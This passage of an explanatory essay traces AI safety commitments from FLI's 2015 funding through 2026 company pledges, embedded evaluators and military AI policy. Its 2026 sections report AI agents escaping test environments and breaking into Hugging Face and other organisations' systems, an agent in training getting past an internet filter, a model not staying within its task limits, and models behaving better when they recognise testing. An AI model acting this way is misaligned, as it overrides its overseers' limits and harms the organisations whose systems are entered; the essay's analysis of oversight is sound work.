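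The money that followed the meeting changed more people's work than the letter did. Within days Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI received over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, about ten times what it had. The first round gave roughly $7 million to 37 teams, including Russell's, Dietterich's and MIRI's. Some academics were evidently willing to work on safety if somebody paid them, as Dietterich had predicted.

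Participants in the 2011 workshop had also wanted $10 million to pay for papers that would persuade the field. The Puerto Rico meeting suggests that a donor can start with far less. A charity with almost no paid staff got the best-known people in AI to endorse safety research, and a much larger sum followed. But the endorsement did not replace independent safety funding. Outsiders had organised the meeting, and the signatories' employers did not cover the applicants' costs.

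The year's concern about safety also led a group that included Musk to launch OpenAI in December, as a non-profit with promised funding of $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI. Conn counted the launch as part of a big year for safety research because it would let some of the best people in the field work on safety problems. OpenAI now competes with other companies, and that competition worries its own staff.

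### The 2017 principles

FLI held another meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar. Participants considered a long list of proposed principles, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One says that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Another says that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the principles, so the call for cooperation had support in the two laboratories best placed to race.

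The principle on racing had little in common with the biologists' agreement apart from the venue. The 1974 letter had named particular experiments, but AI had no agreed safety standards in 2017, so nobody could show that a team had cut a corner. No funder made following the principles a condition of its money. The principle did not prevent a race, and DeepMind and OpenAI went on to compete for years to build the most capable systems. It may have made some researchers more willing to discuss safety with a rival's staff, though that would be hard to measure.

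### How far researchers share the concern

By the 2020s a large part of the field was worried. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. About 70% thought AI safety research should have higher priority. Only around 15% of those invited took part, and the answers predate the systems that alarmed many AI employees in 2026.

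Specialists in the most powerful systems have gone further in saying what developers should do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt together when tests reveal a danger, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. Almost anyone can accept the second statement, because "sufficiently" lets each person choose the threshold.

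Neither result shows that researchers changed their own work. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022. Ng's position in 2015 explains how such a small share can coexist with the survey answers, since a researcher can sincerely want more safety research and expect somebody else to do it.

Petitions from this period show a similar gap. In March 2023 FLI published a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some supposed signatories denied signing it. The leading companies did not pause. In 2025 over 50,000 people signed another FLI letter, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public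 supports it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group yet to back a letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. But hardly any of them were training such systems, so almost none had any such work to stop.

### The employees' letter of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance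 tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers wanted the government's help building tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. The named signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the main employers, endorsed the letter, but nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names. This suggests that many expected speaking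 up to harm them in some way.

In the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the letter, quotes one estimate of how many staff had signed by that evening.

| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

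The staff figures probably include salespeople and others who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was likely higher. Mowshowitz also noted that senior people had signed at a much higher rate than 4%. Musk's company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. Joliot's refusal in 1939 showed that a single capable laboratory can undo an agreement by staying out.

The letter's wording was cautious, and people who wanted stronger action disagreed about whether that was a fault. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the letter existed but thought it understated the danger. He pointed out that if bridge engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. He would have asked for an option to "stop" before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger but thought the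 word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. The organisers asked only for preparation, so people could sign without sharing any particular view of the risk.

The signatories held very different views, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also observed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed a halt. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, and that nobody would stop alone. The signatories therefore agreed on wanting the option, but much less on when to use it.

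John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a reason for signing that does not depend on agreement about the timing. He thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. If the companies are in an assurance game, this matters because the signatures are some evidence that rivals would be careful too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the signatures help less. The signatories' own description of the pressure on each company fits that comparison rather well.

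Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on their own management, as OpenAI's staff did when they got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive. Workers at Google and OpenAI have also written to their employers about military uses of AI. But this letter was aimed at the American government, which the commenter did not expect to give up control over a key military technology. The commenter compared the signatories to physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence despite having built them.

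Events up to December 2026 mostly support the commenter. The employees had asked the government to act, but on 4 September the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on AI safety published an appeal for the companies to coordinate among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California's proposals in November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and that Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act that month. These were still proposals. On 2 December *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) said the previous eleven weeks had brought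 no new laws and no real enforcement.

On 30 November Amodei, the most senior signatory, announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. He also asked Congress for the power to halt dangerous development, and argued that only a law could make every company comply. It is impossible to tell how much the letter influenced the delay, because the summer's break-ins were reason enough for Anthropic to be careful.

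Amodei also tries to use the competition for staff that Karnofsky described. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

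Meanwhile the concern inside the companies has grown. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first. In 1974 Berg could stop a dangerous experiment by not doing it, but if a worried engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic resigns or refuses to work on the next model, the company can give the job to somebody else.

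## Whether AI companies have kept their promises

A company, unlike a worried engineer, can decide not to build its next model. Companies have made many voluntary pledges about such decisions since 2023, and enough time has passed to check whether they kept some of them.

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to share what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models could and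 could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody was assigned to check whether they did.

A year later, Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rated the companies' safety work, judged that most were technically keeping most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, although that ability was listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which a model might need to be capable of before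 it could copy itself.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each of 16 companies, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, one question was whether the company took steps to protect children, and almost any large company could probably cite some step.

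The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks and journalism. For each question, a company got a point if its documents showed that it had taken the action described. It got no point if the researchers found no such documents or judged them insufficient.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first with 25 points each (83%), followed by Google with 80%. Apple came last with four points, though it signed a year after the first group and had less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association of large developers, took the top six places.

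Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 42.5%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the first group's extra time probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did in its ordinary business. If so, part of that group's score reflects what its companies would have done anyway.

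The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, earning eight of a possible 48 points (17%) across three questions. Eleven, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, earned no points. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for catching employees who might steal the weights.

The study scores what companies disclose, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A low score may therefore mean that a company disclosed little, not that it broke a commitment. For example, a company might guard its weights very well but keep its methods private to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accepted this but thought companies could safely say more, since at least one company had publicly answered each of the three questions. They also pointed out that some signatories barely develop their own models and so had few weights to guard.

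High scores should be read with the same caution. The average for labelling was 92%, partly because companies that made no images or sound got the points automatically. Every company got a point for having somewhere to share information, because all of them had joined the same government consortium. Meta got its point on protecting children for working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

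OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming. Yet according to Transformer, a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o tests through in one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A company's documents can show that tests took place, but they rarely show whether bad results would have led anyone to cancel the launch.

The two assessments also disagree about OpenAI's programme of rewards for outsiders. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with OpenAI's models, contrary to the commitment, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for it. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments, or the commitment's wording may have been loose enough to allow both answers.

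Wang and colleagues recommended more precise wording, different promises for different kinds of company, and a public report after, for example, six months. They wanted the report partly because nobody could tell what the companies had changed as a result of signing. Their study is good evidence that outsiders could not check most of the 2023 commitments, but much weaker evidence that companies broke them.

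### A promise with a deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were easier to check. Nine of the companies had also signed the White House list, and the others included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each of the 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company had to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and it promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold.

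In December 2025, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16, so ten of the 16 had kept the first part of the promise. xAI had published only a draft by the month of the Paris summit and finished it in August 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those weren't a result of the pledge. The other seven came afterwards, and most appeared close to the deadline. This is probably the clearest case of a shared promise changing what AI companies did. The companies had promised a document that anybody could look for on a particular date, and writing one required very little of them.

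The more demanding promise, not to build a model that crosses its risk threshold, is weaker because a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. OpenAI's April 2025 revision said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks really had changed, and to acknowledge publicly that it was making the adjustment. This is how a party to an assurance game would behave. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival had been careless, and commercial pressure gives a developer a reason to conclude that its rival was.

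### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023. It announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Of the promises in this section, this was the closest to what supporters of a shared commitment want, because a developer would have paid for difficult safety research out of its own budget.

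OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had "secured to date", meaning what it held or had ordered by the summer of 2023. If its computing power then doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be only 1.25% of the total four years later. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so a manager could refuse a request in any given month without obviously breaking the promise.

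According to Kahn's 2024 news report, OpenAI never gave the team the promised fifth of its computing power and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI dissolved the team and said that it was integrating the work into its wider research.

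OpenAI may have spent more on safety elsewhere in the company, and no outsider had the figures to check. But the team's leader was well placed to know what his own team received. He and a co-founder of the company believed in the danger and had the company's public promise, but this was not enough, because the company needed the same chips for its next product. Rivals also had no reason to complain, because the company had made the promise only to itself. A donor's grant to a university group is much smaller, but the people selling the product cannot take it back.

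### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and listed the precautions each level required. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to take those precautions. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

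Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause automatically. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for improving its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

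Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is correct in the two-developer game, unless the careful developer's own system would have added to the danger. One benefit of the change is that a Risk Report can help outsiders judge whether the system would do so.

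But the same reasoning applied in 2023, when Anthropic also had rivals and promised to pause anyway. Keeping the promise was easy while no model was near the threshold and became harder as models approached it. A donor who had closed a safety charity in 2023 because Anthropic's pledge seemed to make it unnecessary would have seen the pledge dropped in less than two and a half years.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

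By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had nevertheless both held back work they wanted to do. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The Anadolu Agency, Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India reported these events and the decisions that followed, and the companies described several of them in posts.

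| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Internal work on its model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Two weeks of one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
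| 31 August, Anthropic | Hacking tests with outside partners, and for several weeks the riskier training exercises | The three breaches by Claude models |
| By 25 September, OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot |
| 28 September, OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task |

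In every row of the table, the company that held back was the one whose model had caused concern. If a shared promise had been at work, one would expect a developer to stop when a rival's model misbehaved, or two developers to stop together, but neither happened in any of these cases. The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November also involved only Anthropic.

OpenAI's safety framework deserves some credit for the first row. The company had written down in advance what level of hacking ability would call for stricter controls, so its staff could cite that threshold when Astra came near it. The later rows owe more to accidents and to the prospect of having to explain another one. A Senate inquiry, the employees' letter of July and a lot of bad press all preceded the September decisions. We can't separate these pressures from the companies' own alarm, and a company whose software attacks strangers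 also has commercial reasons to stop.

Companies also sacrificed more in some cases than in others. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the August pauses delayed its work by a few weeks at most. It gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product with a launch date. Meta, which had made no promise to pause, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

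In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It then paused some work in August and delayed a training run in November. Seeing a real accident seems to have influenced the company more than its written promise did. That is some comfort to people who trust developers' motives or expect warnings before a catastrophe, but much less if the first serious accident is itself the catastrophe.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

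On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access" for the evaluators.

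Evaluators need to work inside the company because much of the danger arises before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and the safety of that use may depend on how well the company monitors the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, a non-profit that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, hoped to do this work itself, but the argument does not depend on who does it.

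Altman's quick agreement is good evidence that one developer's promise can prompt another's, as the assurance game predicts. But the pledges had other causes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, traces Amodei's essay to researchers who had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the danger. The Hugging Face break-in had also made it harder for any company to say that it could check itself.

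The government then adopted the idea. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to what they called four "layers of controls and audits":

- controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry
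- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problem
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

They also agreed to meet to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

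Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, sets no penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump himself called the arrangement self-policing. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027.

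The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. It is easier to check whether a company has hired an outside evaluator than whether it is "advancing AI safety research". Most of the old weaknesses remain, however. No company has to submit a compliance report to a government agency, and each company can define "independent" to suit itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since brought in evaluators and linked them to the accord. That covers the third layer at two of the six companies that signed. The other four are Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and no agency is responsible for asking what they have done to carry out the accord.

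### What the evaluators may see

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. The choice drew immediate criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, far more than any charity in this field can offer. That investment also makes Accenture an odd choice to evaluate its partner.

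Evaluators and developers then argued over what evaluators could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to a competitor and essential for judging the risk. METR published a list of what evaluators should have, including private interviews with staff and openness about anything the company withheld.

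On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, citing both its September pledge and the accord. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier, reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. So far, only METR has top-tier access.

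OpenAI's programme took longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems assessors found before the assessors published them. In October the company fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who examined the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. His account is one side of a dispute, but evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, so this fear would do damage even if it were mistaken.

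On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo would look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR would examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce, a non-profit, would spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, would help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI itself. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked like contract work, but was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

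Apollo and METR sent teams of the same size to the two companies, but on different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the Apollo statements that Mowshowitz quotes give the details for OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment staff have, except customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and employees whom OpenAI has approved |
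| Control over findings | Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right of reply | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation can continue. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked listeners to imagine being an employee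 who may discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Korbak concluded that Altman's September promise had been an awkward overpromise that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. The article also complains that outsiders who call their work a collaboration with the company are not really independent of it. This seems too strict, since INPO works closely with the nuclear operators it inspects and its reviews are still intrusive. A much better reason for doubt is that the company approves which employees may speak.

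OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The promised access is more than outsiders used to get. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site, while Apollo will have four months.

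Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had plausibly kept its promise in the accord, which asks only for an independent assessment, but had not kept Altman's September pledge. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself by the accord, a weaker promise to the government has let it avoid a stronger one to the public. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would instead lead to the full access Altman had described.

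Outside pressure was also at its height. California sued OpenAI that same week, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interpreted the company's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. That goes a little further than OpenAI's statement, which says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Still, the order of events suggests that the break-in created the demand, Anthropic's promise shaped it, and OpenAI delivered what its lawyers would accept, which was somewhat less than its critics wanted.

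It is still unclear who will pay for evaluations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a business model. Anthropic pays Accenture, but it was also discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves, which means donors would pay to find out whether a developer keeps its promises. This arrangement is expensive for a small charity and convenient for a very rich company, but it also leaves the evaluator with the least to lose from giving the developer a bad report.

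Apollo's right to describe what it could not examine may prove to be the most useful term in any of these agreements. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company that scored no points had broken its promise or just said nothing. But if Apollo asks OpenAI to vouch for something an employee said and OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish the refusal.

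## Whether military funders can share the commitment

Armed forces have their own reasons to fear AI that misbehaves, since their people work closest to it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing two British airmen and an American pilot. The US Air Force has paid for safety devices for its crews. One, on the F-16 fighter, takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, pulls the aircraft up and hands back control. It has saved more than ten pilots.

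A military funder can also attach conditions to its money, as NIH did after Asilomar. The US Defense Department already does this for experiments on people. A university it funds cannot start such a study until a department official has reviewed how the university will protect the volunteers. The department could similarly require safety tests from every AI laboratory it funds.

Even rival forces have kept promises to each other. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop staging mock attacks on each other's ships and manoeuvring dangerously close to them, and their officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement had no inspectors, but a ship's crew could see when the other side broke it.

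The first doubt is about rivalry, because an armed force may expect to lose a war if it loses the race, while a company would lose a prize. In the two-developer game, a developer facing a careful rival keeps its own promise only if its loss from a disaster would exceed 15. If it also lost 10 by finishing second, its loss from a disaster would have to exceed 40.

The American military has also put readiness ahead of preventing accidents before. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, warned that some of the weapons kept loaded on aircraft were not safe enough in a fire or a crash. The Air Force kept loading missiles with warheads of doubtful safety onto its alert bombers until 1990. Sandia's engineers had secret clearances, knew the weapons better than anyone and worked for the same government, but it still took them about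 sixteen years to get the practice stopped.

People without clearances have much less chance of finding out. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel co-led by Elon Musk, to recommend ways of keeping America's military advantage. Two months later a federal judge described the panel's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). A classified AI programme will be even harder to observe than this advisory panel.

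An armed force also wants a system that carries out its commanders' orders, including orders to kill. A weapon that reliably strikes only the people its operator selects is safe by military standards but not friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. The shared commitment requires less than friendliness, though, and a general who cares nothing for the enemy's welfare can still sincerely want to avoid a machine that nobody controls.

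### What the Defense Department has promised

Three documents contain most of the American military's public promises about AI.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles for AI, 2020 | The Defense Department, as internal policy | Human responsibility, less unintended bias, methods that staff can understand and audit, testing for defined uses, a way to switch systems off | No penalty, and a later secretary can rewrite them |
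| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 2012, revised 2023 | The armed services and the department's agencies | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior approval of some weapons | Cyber tools and unarmed systems, some defensive weapons, and waivers for urgent military need |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nobody in law, though more than 50 states have endorsed it | Legal use, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, training, testing, a way to switch systems off | No inspection, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it |

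Directive 3000.09 allows the US Department of Defense to build autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before use. People often mistake the directive for a ban on killer robots or a rule that a person must approve every shot. If the army wanted a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds, the officials would have to be satisfied that it would stay within the area and time its commander intended, and that testers had tried it in realistic conditions. A supervised gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles doesn't need these officials' approval, because no sailor could react fast enough to authorize each shot.

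The directive is more binding than the other two documents, since officers must obey it and Congress has required the department to report any changes. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, which is when commanders are most tempted to skip precautions.

The Political Declaration is a voluntary pledge between states. An early version, published in February 2023, included a sentence asking them to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence from the final version in November.

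None of the three deals directly with loss of control over advanced AI. The nearest provision is the principle that engineers must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, which the declaration repeats in similar words. This principle assumes that the off switch works, whereas Yudkowsky asked in 2013 what to do about a system with a reason to block the switch. The directive's first version, already published by then, used the phrase "loss of control" to mean losing a weapon to unauthorized parties, such as an enemy hacker.

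The exception for cyber tools matters more now than in 2012. If a military laboratory built agents like those that broke into Hugging Face and the agents escaped, Directive 3000.09 would not apply to them, and the principles would apply only as general policy.

The department's recent priorities do not suggest that it will close these gaps soon. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment between a system's goals and its makers' intentions. Congress was more cautious. In the defence act for 2026, it ordered the department to set up a committee to study more advanced AI, including AGI, and how to govern it, though the committee can't stop a project.

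### What DARPA pays for

In 2014 Stuart Russell doubted that DARPA would fund AI safety until researchers had a technical framework for it. Within three years DARPA was funding a good deal of research on making AI dependable. In 2018 it announced a $2 billion campaign for new and existing AI programmes, whose aims included more robust and understandable systems. DARPA budgets by programme, not by purpose, so nobody can say how much of the $2 billion went to safety.

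DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid for methods that let a system give reasons for its decisions. In a retrospective, Gunning and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough, and could worsen it by giving them too much to think about. They were most useful when the AI was wrong. The research therefore helped show when a person can catch a machine's mistake, which matters for any rule that relies on human judgement.

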